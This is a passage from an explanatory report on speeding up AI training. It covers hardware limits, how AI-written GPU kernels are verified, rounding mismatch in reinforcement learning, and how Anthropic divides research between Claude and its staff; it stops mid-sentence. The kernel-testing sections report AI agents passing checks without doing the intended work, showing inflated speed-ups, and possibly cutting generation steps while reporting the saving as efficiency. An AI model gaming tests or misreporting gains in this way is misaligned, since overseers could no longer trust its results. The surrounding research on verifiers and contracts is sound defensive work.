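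Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger systems changed the learning procedure more often. The gap also appeared within four of the five models they compared, so differences between models can't fully explain it. But effort settings also varied within each model. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% to 64%, and the typical number of test evaluations among the OpenAI models rose from 4 to 16. The extra testing alone could have improved the scores.

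The tasks differed too. In one, agents got perfect scores by replacing reinforcement learning with imitation of optimal moves. Without that task, the two averages are 0.182 and 0.128. A fairer test would give the same agent the same task and randomly decide whether it may change the learning procedure.

### The hardware ceiling

Chi and colleagues focused on learning algorithms partly because the gains from speeding up execution are limited. Rewriting a kernel can't make it run faster than the chip allows.

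Utilization gives a simple upper limit. If a run achieves a share $u$ of the chips' peak speed, perfect execution of the same operations would be $1/u$ times as fast. At 40% utilization, that is

$$\frac{1}{0.4} = 2.5.$$

A developer would reach this limit after about 91 successive 1% cuts in training time, each the size of AlphaEvolve's cut for Gemini. On a fixed budget, that speedup is equivalent to 2.5 times the compute, which removes about 13% of the reducible loss by the original Chinchilla fit, or 15% by the later one.

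The practical limit is lower, because chips also have to move data. If a kernel does $I$ operations for each byte it moves, and memory delivers $B$ bytes a second, the kernel can't exceed $I \times B$ operations a second, even if the chip's peak is higher. Engineers call the lower of these two limits the roofline.

The speedrun's first record already used its chips fairly efficiently. By the formula $C \approx 6ND$, training 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about $7.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Eight H100s did this in 45 minutes, so each averaged about 344 trillion operations a second, or about 35% of its 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion. Running the same operations at peak speed would have been at most 2.9 times as fast, so the 31-fold speed-up must have come mostly from changing the operations themselves.

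Some ways around this ceiling still preserve behavior. When Muon multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, the result is symmetric, so one contributor wrote a kernel that computes one half and copies it to the other, which halves the arithmetic. Lower precision raises the peak, as DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers did, but its larger rounding errors require a looser tolerance.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this kind of optimization is bounded but recurs with new hardware. Suppose each new chip has twice the peak speed of the last, but existing code reaches only 20% of that peak until engineers tune it back up to 40%. Each round of tuning doubles the code's speed on the new chip, but after three generations the tuned code is eight times as fast only because the peak is eight times as high. Engineers would have to keep tuning the code just to benefit fully from the new chips.

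The ceiling doesn't limit what developers discover with the saved compute, since a better learning algorithm can keep paying off in every later run.

### Gains that grow with scale

How much a change to learning helps can depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work METR summarizes, found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations that help more at larger scales, such as the Transformer and Chinchilla's balance between model size and data.

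The scaling formula shows how this can happen. Faster execution multiplies the effective compute by some factor, which stays the same for larger runs if utilization improves equally. A better algorithm can instead raise the exponent $\gamma$, so that loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose a new algorithm raises the exponent by 10% and only matches the old one at a small budget $C_0$. At a larger budget $C$, it is worth as much as multiplying the old algorithm's compute by

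$$\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{0.1}.$$

That factor is 2 when the budget is a thousand times $C_0$ and 4 when it is a million times $C_0$. In a contest with a budget of $C_0$, the new algorithm would show no gain, while a trick that helps only small models could set a record.

Jordan accepts that some of the speedrun's methods probably won't work at larger scales. He scaled up the October 2024 code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the size of the contest's model. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of commonsense reasoning for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. In the contest, the October code was about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's. The two comparisons use different measures of quality, but they suggest that much of the gain carried over to the larger model.

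## Testing whether AI-written GPU code computes the same thing

A faster kernel and a changed learning rule can both pass the speedrun's final-loss test, so passing doesn't show that the new code computes the same thing as the old. Tests of individual kernels compare the outputs of the old and new code directly. The comparison has to be automatic, since AI agents can write kernels faster than engineers can read them.

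### How KernelBench tests a kernel

Many current tests resemble the one that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, designed for language models. It has 250 tasks, each with a working reference program in PyTorch. Some references are a single operation, and others are a whole model. The language model has to write a faster replacement, which the software tests as follows:

1. It generates a random input with the shape and number format that the task prescribes.
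2. It runs the reference and the replacement on this input and compares the outputs.
3. It repeats this with new random inputs, five in all, and accepts the replacement if the outputs agree.
4. It times both programs.

The score is the share of tasks on which the replacement is both correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the reference. Evaluators can raise $p$ as models improve.

Two outputs agree if every number $x$ from the new program is close enough to the corresponding number $y$ from the reference. The usual rule is

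$$|x - y| \le a + r\,|y|,$$

where $a$ is an absolute tolerance and $r$ a relative one. With both at 0.01, a reference value of 2 allows anything from 1.97 to 2.03. A reference value of 0.001 allows zero, so a kernel that returned nothing but zeros would pass on any task whose true outputs were all below 0.01.

### Why someone has to choose the tolerance

A tolerance of zero would reject many correct kernels, because the order of additions affects rounding. In the 16-bit format fp16, for example, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart. There is no 2,049, so $2048 + 1$ rounds to 2,048, and the same three numbers can have two different sums:

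$$(1 + 2048) - 2048 = 0, \qquad 1 + (2048 - 2048) = 1.$$

Most differences are far smaller than this. But fast kernels often regroup sums, as AlphaEvolve's tiles did, and large numbers sometimes cancel.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, derive the tolerance from the length of the sum. For $N$ terms they allow an error of about

$$4\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

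times a factor for the size of the numbers, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative gap between neighboring numbers in the format. For 4,096 numbers of about one, this gives 0.00003 in the usual 32-bit format and 0.25 in fp16. The square root is reasonable if rounding errors go up about as often as down and so partly cancel. If they all went the same way, the total error could grow in proportion to $N$, which for this sum is 64 times as much. So even a derived tolerance involves a judgment about how unlucky a correct kernel may be, and the factor of 4 is a choice too.

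Developers choose very different tolerances. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six verifiers for AI-written kernels and found tolerances from 0.00001 to 0.01. Accounts of KernelBench's tolerance also differ. The version in *KernelAudit* used 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones, while *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) gives an absolute tolerance of 0.00001 and a relative one of 0.01.

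Dipankar Sarkar, who wrote the calibration paper, tested a tighter tolerance. He ran kernels known to be correct, found the error that 95% of the measurements stayed below, and set the tolerance at 1.5 times that level. According to Shah and Shrestha, this raised the share of faulty results caught from 73.2% to 82.4%, but it also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct results, where the old tolerances had rejected none. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed error would do. A small error in a single picture may not matter, but numerical differences can build up over a reinforcement learning run.

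### Nine planted errors

A test can also miss errors because it tries too few inputs. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, collected 24 kernels, 15 of them correct and 9 with errors he had planted. He modeled the errors on mistakes that language models make when they copy a formula into code. For example, one kernel dropped a factor of one half, one overwrote a running total instead of adding to it, and two omitted a square root. All nine passed the usual kind of test, which uses one fixed input shape for each kernel.

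Sarkar then tested every kernel on varied shapes, with sizes such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. Each kernel ran on 30 random cases in each of two number formats, about 1,440 cases in total. The reference did its calculations on an ordinary processor in a 64-bit format and rounded only the final result. Sarkar fixed an absolute tolerance in advance for each operation and format. The new test caught all nine errors and passed all 15 correct kernels.

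One of the errors shows why the shapes matter. A GPU kernel often reads a row of numbers in blocks whose width is a power of two, and fills any leftover places with a dummy value. For softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, the dummy has to be minus infinity, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$ adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel used 0, so each dummy added $e^0 = 1$. For a row of three zero scores in a block of four, the correct weights are one third each, but the faulty kernel returns one quarter. A row of 256 fills its blocks completely, so it needs no dummy values and the error doesn't occur. This kernel failed 13 of the 30 random cases and 6 of 10 cases with awkward sizes, but none of 10 cases with regular sizes.

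Other errors, such as the missing factor of one half, gave wrong answers at almost every shape. Sarkar explains that the fixed-shape test missed them because its tolerance was larger than the error. The tolerance must have been very loose, since omitting the factor doubles every output. A tighter tolerance at the original shape would have caught these errors, so the test needed varied shapes only for errors like the one in softmax.

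He repeated the experiment on five types of GPU after adding a correct and a faulty version of FlashAttention. The faulty version left out the step that shrinks the old totals when a new block contains a larger score. On every GPU, the test caught all 10 errors and passed all 16 correct kernels.

The experiment doesn't measure how often real models make such errors, because Sarkar planted them, as he acknowledges. It is also too small to show that the test catches nearly all errors. A test that misses a quarter of all errors would still catch all nine planted errors about 7% of the time. Sarkar also chose the errors, shapes and tolerances himself, so the test may suit these errors better than ones he didn't think of.

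### Checking kernels that had already passed

To measure an error rate for real AI-written code, Shah and Shrestha tested 2,638 kernels from a public collection of training examples for a kernel-writing model. Another team's software had recorded a speed-up for each kernel, which Shah and Shrestha treat as a sign that the kernel had been accepted as correct. They found that 62.1% of the kernels broke at least one of their rules and 39.5% failed a check that involves no tolerance.

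Most of the second figure comes from one unusual check. The verifier puts infinities and NaNs (the code for an undefined result, such as $0/0$) into the input and requires them to appear in the same places as in the reference's output. Without this check, the share of kernels failing a tolerance-free check drops from 39.5% to 8.7%. Whether the check is fair depends on how the kernel is used. An engineer training a model may rely on a NaN to notice a fault, and a kernel that turns it into an ordinary number hides that fault. The check doesn't matter for a kernel that never receives such inputs. Leaving it out also lowers the broader figure, from 62.1% to 42.9%, though some of those failures again depend on tolerances.

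In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues ran 716 kernels through the six verifiers and their own, more thorough audit. Among the kernels that a verifier had accepted and the audit could decide on, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed it. Most of the failed kernels gave correct outputs but called an existing library routine for work that the task required them to do themselves. This breaks the rules of a kernel-writing test, but it preserves behavior. In the two main collections, the audit found wrong outputs in only 4 to 10% of the accepted kernels, which is the more relevant figure for anyone who just wants the same calculation done faster.

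Verifiers also reject correct kernels. Of the 172 kernels that passed the audit, each verifier rejected between 9 and 21, or 5 to 12%. The audit avoids some errors by giving no verdict when the evidence is inconclusive, as happened for 147 of the 716 kernels. When the researchers used it to choose one kernel per task, it found an acceptable one for only 62 of 232 tasks. Human reviewers judged one of those 62 unfit and had not reviewed one other. The six existing verifiers chose a kernel for 40 to 90% of the tasks, but reviewers judged 15 to 40% of those kernels unfit.

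Agents have sometimes passed a test without doing the intended work. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the best model's code appeared to run 1.43 times as fast as the baseline, but with hidden tests and a more realistic baseline it ran at only 0.88 times the baseline's speed.

### Taking the test cases from production

A company can record which shapes it uses instead of guessing which ones matter. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, built a benchmark, Atrex-Bench, from records of Alibaba's computing clusters, which have more than 10,000 AI chips. It contains 30 operations and 440 shapes, and weights each operation based on its share of chip time. Five operations make up about 64% of the total weight, so an agent can't earn a high score by speeding up rarely used code.

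The best of six agents reached 10.7% of the hardware's maximum speed. Some agents also passed the correctness test without writing all the kernel code the task required. Qwen3.7-Max produced correct results 84.8% of the time, but its adoption of the required kernel language was only 43.8%, because many of its programs used existing PyTorch functions instead.

Developers can use production records to see which errors would do the most damage today, but the records are less helpful for finding rare errors. Yang and colleagues group similar input lengths together to keep the benchmark small, and this grouping may leave out the unusual length at which a kernel like Sarkar's softmax fails. The records also come from serving models to users, so developers who want to test training kernels would have to collect their own.

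### A contract that the agent can't change

These tests don't settle what else an agent may change to make a program faster. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Sol-H3*, when they sped up MiniMax-H3, a video generation model with 33 billion parameters. An agent searched for faster kernels and memory layouts under a "generation contract" that it could not alter. Without such a contract, they point out, an agent might quietly reduce the number of steps the model takes to generate a video and report the time saved as an efficiency gain.

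The team also sorted the agent's changes by how closely the results match those of the original code. Some changes only rearrange data and leave every bit the same, such as packing three exchanges of data between chips into one. Others fuse several operations, which can change the rounding. A third group is explicitly approximate, such as sending 8-bit numbers between chips, and the team validated these changes separately.

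The contract guarantees that a reported speed-up compares two ways of doing the same job. The outputs may still differ because the agent can choose among number formats, so those choices need to be checked with a numerical test that has a tolerance. The drawback is that the agent has to pass up any saving that would change the job.

In this project the forbidden kind of saving was large. The researchers themselves replaced 49 steps at full resolution with four at half the width and height, followed by three at full resolution. Counting pixels and steps alone, that is about a twelfth of the work:

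$$\frac{4 \times \tfrac14 + 3}{49} \approx \frac{1}{12}.$$

The estimate is rough because a different model carries out the last three steps, but it suggests that much of the reported 30-fold speed-up came from people's decision to change the model's behavior. Whoever writes the contract makes the same kind of decision by determining which changes count as mere efficiency.

### Proving that two programs are equivalent

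A test checks only a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues describe their tool in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It handles matrix multiplication, convolution and several forms of attention. The checker is sound, meaning it never certifies two programs as equivalent when they differ. It is also complete for a defined class of kernels, meaning it can certify every equivalent pair in that class.

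*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write proofs that, for every allowed input, a GPU kernel finishes without a fault and gives the same output as the PyTorch reference. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, rejects a proof if the agent has made a mistake, rather than accepting a false theorem.

A proof can catch errors that even extensive testing can miss. In one of the paper's examples, a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines is missing one instruction that makes threads wait for each other. One thread may then overwrite data that another is still reading. On a particular chip, the threads may always happen to finish in the right order, so the kernel passes every test there. LARK rejects the kernel and identifies the two threads that conflict. Among ten kernels from widely used serving software, LARK proved nine correct and found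 a real error of this type in the tenth. It also proved 10 of 12 basic benchmark kernels correct with the model GLM 5.3, and all five more complex ones with Opus 5.5.

LARK's proofs apply to exact real numbers, however, for which the order of addition makes no difference. Two kernels that add 1, 2,048 and −2,048 in different orders therefore count as equivalent, even if one returns 0 and the other 1 in fp16. Zhang and colleagues leave rounding to ordinary tests, so someone still has to pick a tolerance. People also have to check the mathematical description of the chip, the meaning of each instruction and the specification of the task. They do this once, before any agent writes a kernel, which is much less work than reading every kernel. A kernel rejected because its proof failed may still be correct.

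Another option is to require exact equality. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 189 small Lean functions and asked for faster versions, each with a proof that it returns the same result for every input. The agent succeeded for 156. The median speed-up over all 189 was only about 12%, but in one case the agent replaced an exponential search with a table and made the function more than 4,000 times as fast. Both versions are exactly equal, so preserving behavior doesn't limit an agent to small adjustments.

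Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues first had agents translate existing programs into it. After optimization, the translated applications still ran at about a seventh of the speed of the originals.

Exact equality has the opposite problem from LARK's standard. It rules out any regrouping of a sum that changes the rounding, and therefore many of the usual ways to speed up a kernel. Ye and colleagues note that allowing them requires replacing equality with a weaker requirement, such as a limit on the relative error. A proof could then show that a kernel always stays within the limit, but not that the limit is right for training a model.

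### Leaving the last check to an engineer

Many teams still rely on people to check the code. When Google researchers used AlphaEvolve on encryption software, a programmer reviewed the best program before merging it into the library. In May 2026, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* said that an automatic equivalence check could reduce this work, but called such a check "currently an unsolved research problem". Driscoll and colleagues had published their checker half a year earlier, but it is for GPU kernels in machine learning, and the encryption code ran on Google's TPUs.

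Reviewing only the winner of a long search saves time, since an engineer who had to read every candidate would soon become the slowest part of the process. Review doesn't guarantee that the code is correct, because a missing instruction in 300 similar lines is easy to overlook and experts don't always agree. The two reviewers who checked *KernelAudit*'s verdicts disagreed on 29 of 120 kernels, and a third person settled those cases.

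A reviewer can question the reference itself. The tests and proofs all use the old program as the standard, so if it contains a mistake, they will accept a new kernel that reproduces the mistake and reject one that corrects it. Li and colleagues, who ran that audit, found a task whose reference program outputs only zeros. A generated program matched the reference's first outputs by returning a stored zero. The task's author presumably wanted something else, but no comparison with the reference could have revealed that.

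## Faster text generation that disturbed reinforcement learning

Kernel tests accept small numerical differences because they do no harm in most uses of a model. In reinforcement learning, such differences have ruined training runs, even though the text-generation and training programs held the same model and did mathematically the same calculation. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and Fu (2025) blame these failures on the push for faster text generation.

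### Two programs for one model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by repeating three steps. The model generates several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and an update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. Generating the answers can take most of the training time. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 70% for one model with 32 billion parameters, so doubling the speed of generation would shorten that run by about 35%.

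In reinforcement learning, developers often generate text with a program built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute updates to the model's parameters with another, such as FSDP. The generator writes one token at a time, while the training program processes a finished answer all at once. Both load the same parameters, but their kernels add numbers in different orders, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

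### Learning from another program's text

Researchers call a model's rule for choosing the next token its policy. Let $\pi$ be the policy as the training program computes it and $\mu$ the policy as the generator computes it. In its simplest form, the update for an answer $y$ with reward $R(y)$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the learning rate. This raises the expected reward of $\pi$ on average, but only if the answers come from $\pi$. In practice they come from $\mu$.

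Suppose a problem has two equally good answers, A and B, each with a reward of 1. The training program gives each a probability of 50%, but the generator writes A 60% of the time. With one adjustable parameter that favors A over B, the gradient is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. If the answers came from $\pi$, the average update would be zero, as it should be. With the generator's answers it is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1,$$

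so training makes A more likely although A is no better than B.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this part of the update the drift. Developers usually subtract the average reward for the problem, which would remove the drift here because both answers would then score zero. But the drift returns within longer answers, because a half-written answer that is going well has an above-average expected reward. The drift then affects the choice of the next token as it did the choice between A and B.

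### How errors add up over a long answer

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so differences in log-probability add up. Suppose the two programs differ by 0.001 on every token, which changes each probability by 0.1%. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, they partly cancel, and their typical total over $T$ tokens is $0.001\sqrt{T}$. If the errors all have the same sign, the total is $0.001\,T$.

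| Length of answer | Total with independent errors | Total with errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.01 (ratio changes by 1%) | 0.1 (by 11%) |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.03 (by 3%) | 1 (2.7-fold) |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.1 (by 11%) | 10 (about 22,000-fold) |

Both kinds of error look harmless at 100 tokens, so an engineer who set the error tolerance using short outputs could approve a generator that fails on long ones. Faster generation also makes long answers practical, much as FlashAttention made it practical to train on longer inputs.

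Real errors fall between the two columns. They share some direction because the generator sampled the text, so tokens to which it gives too high a probability appear more often than tokens to which it gives too low a probability. The resulting average gap in log probability per token is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that the KL divergence stayed around 0.001 in a run that trained smoothly on answers of up to 4,096 tokens. If that figure is an average per token, the gap for the longest answers would be about 4.1, or a 60-fold difference in probability.

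The error in the update can grow faster still. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on it that rises with the square of the answer's length. The limit rises this fast because a longer answer has more token errors to add up, and because later tokens follow text that has moved further from what the training program would have written. In the paper's runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, which raises the limit at least ninefold. The actual error may grow much more slowly, since *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that classical limits of this form are too loose to guarantee anything for long answers.

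### Training runs that collapsed

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues drew attention to the problem, using a 32-billion-parameter model on 32 H100 chips. With the same parameters, vLLM gave certain tokens a probability of 1 and FSDP gave them a probability of 0. The team suspected vLLM and patched it to report the exact probabilities it had sampled from and to compute its last layer in 32-bit precision. This helped, but a gap remained. In their 2026 talk, however, Yao and colleagues said the mismatch may be negligible on simple tasks, and correcting it did not consistently help a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

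A collapse can have many causes, such as a badly chosen learning rate, so the best evidence comes from removing the mismatch and changing nothing else. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) did this with VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. The researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on math problems, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. The vLLM run improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.753. On separate competition problems, the vLLM run's final score was 0.067 and the VeXact run's was 0.534.

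The average difference per token was small in these experiments, but a few tokens differed greatly. In one answer, the generator wrote "The problem states that", while the training program ranked a colon and a line break first after "states".

### Weighting answers by the probability ratio

The usual remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each update by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. In the example above, A gets a weight of $0.5/0.6$ and B a weight of $0.5/0.4$. The average update is then zero again.

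However, a few weights can be very large. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.5, the weight is 500, and that token can dominate the update. Yao and colleagues therefore cap the weight at a constant, which keeps training stable but brings back some of the bias.

A developer also has to decide whether to weight individual tokens or whole answers. Weighting each token separately ignores the mismatch in the text before it. Weighting the whole answer corrects for that mismatch too, but Li and Liu (2025) show that the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with length. If each token multiplies the variance by 1.001, the variance grows 2.7-fold over 1,000 tokens and about 22,000-fold over 10,000.

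Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, using 1,460 math problems that a small model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should bring the model's accuracy on them close to 100%. In one training framework, the uncorrected run peaked at 73% before it collapsed. Capping token weights raised the peak to 82% but only delayed the collapse. Weighting whole answers, and leaving out those with weights above the cap, kept training stable and reached 95%, but the model learned slowly. Neither choice is reliably better, because Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite on another model, where capped token weights were the only correction that prevented collapse.

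Mixture-of-experts models are harder to correct, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. For one such model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated a limit on the noise in the update that was more than twenty times as high with exact weights as with none. They propose a cap of

$$1 + \lambda(1-p),$$

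where $p$ is the probability the training program gives the token and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda = 1$, a token with a probability of 0.1 can have a weight of up to 1.9, and one with a probability of 0.99 only up to 1.01. The same numerical disturbance moves the ratio much less for a confident token, so a ratio well above one is more suspicious there. This cap gave the best average score on all three models they tested.

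Weighting requires an extra forward pass, because the training program has to compute its own probabilities for the generated text. Qi and colleagues estimate the overhead at about 25%, excluding text generation and counting a backward pass as two forward passes. By that count, the update grows from the equivalent of three forward passes to four, so the extra pass is a quarter of the new total but a third more work than before. Some setups need this pass anyway.

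Even with perfect weights, training optimizes the policy as the training program computes it, while users receive text from the generator. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that the generator's policy should be the objective. It isn't obvious which program should be the standard here, whereas a kernel test uses the old program.

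### A finer number format

Qi and colleagues traced the mismatch to BF16, the usual 16-bit format. BF16 uses 8 bits for a number's range and 7 for its precision, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16, an older format of the same size, uses 5 bits for range and 10 for precision, so its next number after 1 is about 1.00098. Rounding errors are therefore about eight times smaller with FP16, and the measured mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller.

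After switching both programs to FP16, the team reached 99% accuracy on its test with plain importance sampling, and the various corrections performed almost equally well. FP16 ran as fast as BF16 but has a narrower range. Its largest value is about 66,000, and its smallest ordinary positive value is about 0.00006. To avoid losing small gradients, training programs multiply the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards. Very large models may need more care to avoid overflow.

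The team also tried generating text in 32-bit precision while training in BF16. That run was stable, but generation was almost three times slower. If generation takes 70% of a run, the whole run would take about 2.4 times as long:

$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 = 2.4.$$

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Thinking Machines Lab removed the mismatch completely by fixing the order of additions. Without this fix, the lab got 80 different answers when it asked a large language model the same question 1,000 times, even though the program was set to always choose the most likely token. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

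The cause was the number of other requests the generator was handling at the time. A generator processes requests in batches. When a batch is small, a kernel may split one long sum among several processing units to keep them all busy, which changes the rounding. The same request can therefore get different answers depending on how busy the server is.

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each result in the same order whatever the batch size. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250 when it needs four units of work, and into a different number of parts otherwise. The batch-invariant kernel always makes parts of 256 until fewer remain, which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

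This alone doesn't make the generator match the training program, so the laboratory also changed the training program so that the two matched bit for bit. It then compared three reinforcement learning runs. In the run without any correction, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the time the KL divergence jumped. The run with weighting and the run with matching programs both went smoothly, and the divergence in the latter was exactly zero.

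Deterministic generation is slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The 61.5% figure in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* matches the increase in time from 26 to 42 seconds, whereas throughput fell by about 38%. If generation takes up 70% of a run's time, making it take 1.6 times as long would lengthen the run by about 43%. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into speed, so better kernels should reduce the slowdown.

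### Does the mismatch grow during training?

Zhang and colleagues doubt that rounding fully explains the mismatch. In their runs, the mismatch grew during training and rose sharply around step 300, when accuracy collapsed. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low, although this doesn't change how the programs round. They suspect that training can move the parameters into regions where the same rounding errors have larger effects. Switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse in their experiment.

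Their remedy is to halve the learning rate repeatedly after a sudden increase in answer length, which they use as an early warning. This requires no extra pass or slower kernel, but the model learns more slowly once the rate falls.

By contrast, Li, Zhou and Lan found that the numerical part of the mismatch stayed roughly constant, but they trained small models for only 40 steps and deliberately studied runs that had not yet collapsed. The VeXact experiment suggests how both findings could be true. Rounding differences started the trouble there, since removing them prevented it, but biased updates may then have made the differences worse. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse.

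### Using the correction to go faster

A correction that tolerates some mismatch lets developers accept more of it. Yao and colleagues used the correction while generating text with 8-bit numbers, which is faster but increases the mismatch. The trained model got worse without weighting, but with capped weights it matched the results of 16-bit generation.

Other developers save time by letting the generator keep producing text with old parameters while the training program computes new ones. The policy that produces the text is then outdated as well as rounded differently. Li, Zhou and Lan tested 8-bit generation and outdated parameters separately on an arithmetic puzzle, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Ordinary training, with 16-bit generation and current parameters, raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%. Without a correction, training with 8-bit generation reached 26.4%, and training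 with generator parameters that were never refreshed ended at 0.2%.

One correction, score centering, subtracts the average push caused by the generator's choice of tokens, which is 0.1 in the example of A and B. It brought training with 8-bit generation back to 46.5%, but reached only 12.2% when the generator used outdated parameters. Adding importance weights raised that to 32.0%, still well short of ordinary training. The rounding error stays about the same size over these short runs, while the gap between old and new parameters widens with every update. A developer who has corrected for one speed-up may therefore need a different correction before adding another.

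## Anthropic's division of work between Claude and its researchers

A program can time a piece of training code and compare its output with that of the old code, but no program can reliably determine whether an investigation is worth continuing. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude now writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments, while people still choose most of the goals. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, gives figures for both sides of this division, all of them self-reported.

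### The training-code test

Anthropic runs the same test each time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic sets the goal and the checks in advance, and Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

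Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The starting code must have left a lot, since a 52-fold speed-up requires it to have run at no more than 1/52 of the chip's peak speed, or about 2%, unless Claude also reduced the number of operations. AlphaEvolve had much less room with the Gemini kernel, which Google's engineers had already tuned by hand. By the original Chinchilla fit, a real 52-fold speed-up of training on a fixed budget would remove almost half of a model's reducible loss.

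As Anthropic points out, the comparison between Claude models is more useful because they all start from the same code. The comparison with a person is harder to interpret because the essay gives the researcher's hours but not Claude's, and it doesn't say how far a researcher would get in a month. It also doesn't explain what the correctness checks compare. If the checks compare only the final loss, as the NanoGPT speedrun does, some of the gain could come from changes to what the model learns.

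### Research with a score that people set

Claude can also do research that changes a model's behavior if people supply a score. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model performs only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it performs as well as it would after training on correct answers.

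Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours, so the researchers gained more per hour. The later percentage points were presumably harder to get, though.

The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and an agent working only to raise the score would have had no reason to check whether it would.

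Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. Correctness checks for these are hard to write. A researcher who abandons an idea usually doesn't find out whether it would have worked, and a badly chosen problem can still lead to correct code and sound experiments that nobody needs.

Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems because ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But Gundlach and colleagues traced the largest efficiency gains to innovations such as the Transformer, so the choices behind these rare innovations could still determine much of the long-run pace of progress, even if they take little time.

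### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment using real sessions from January to March 2026 in Claude Code, its coding tool. Researchers were using it to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed a Claude model only the work up to that moment and asked it for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

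Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Since the researcher had chosen badly at all 129 moments, even a mediocre alternative would often have won. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of how Claude would do in ordinary research. Suppose researchers choose badly at a share $q$ of all moments, and Mythos Preview wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest. Its overall share of wins is

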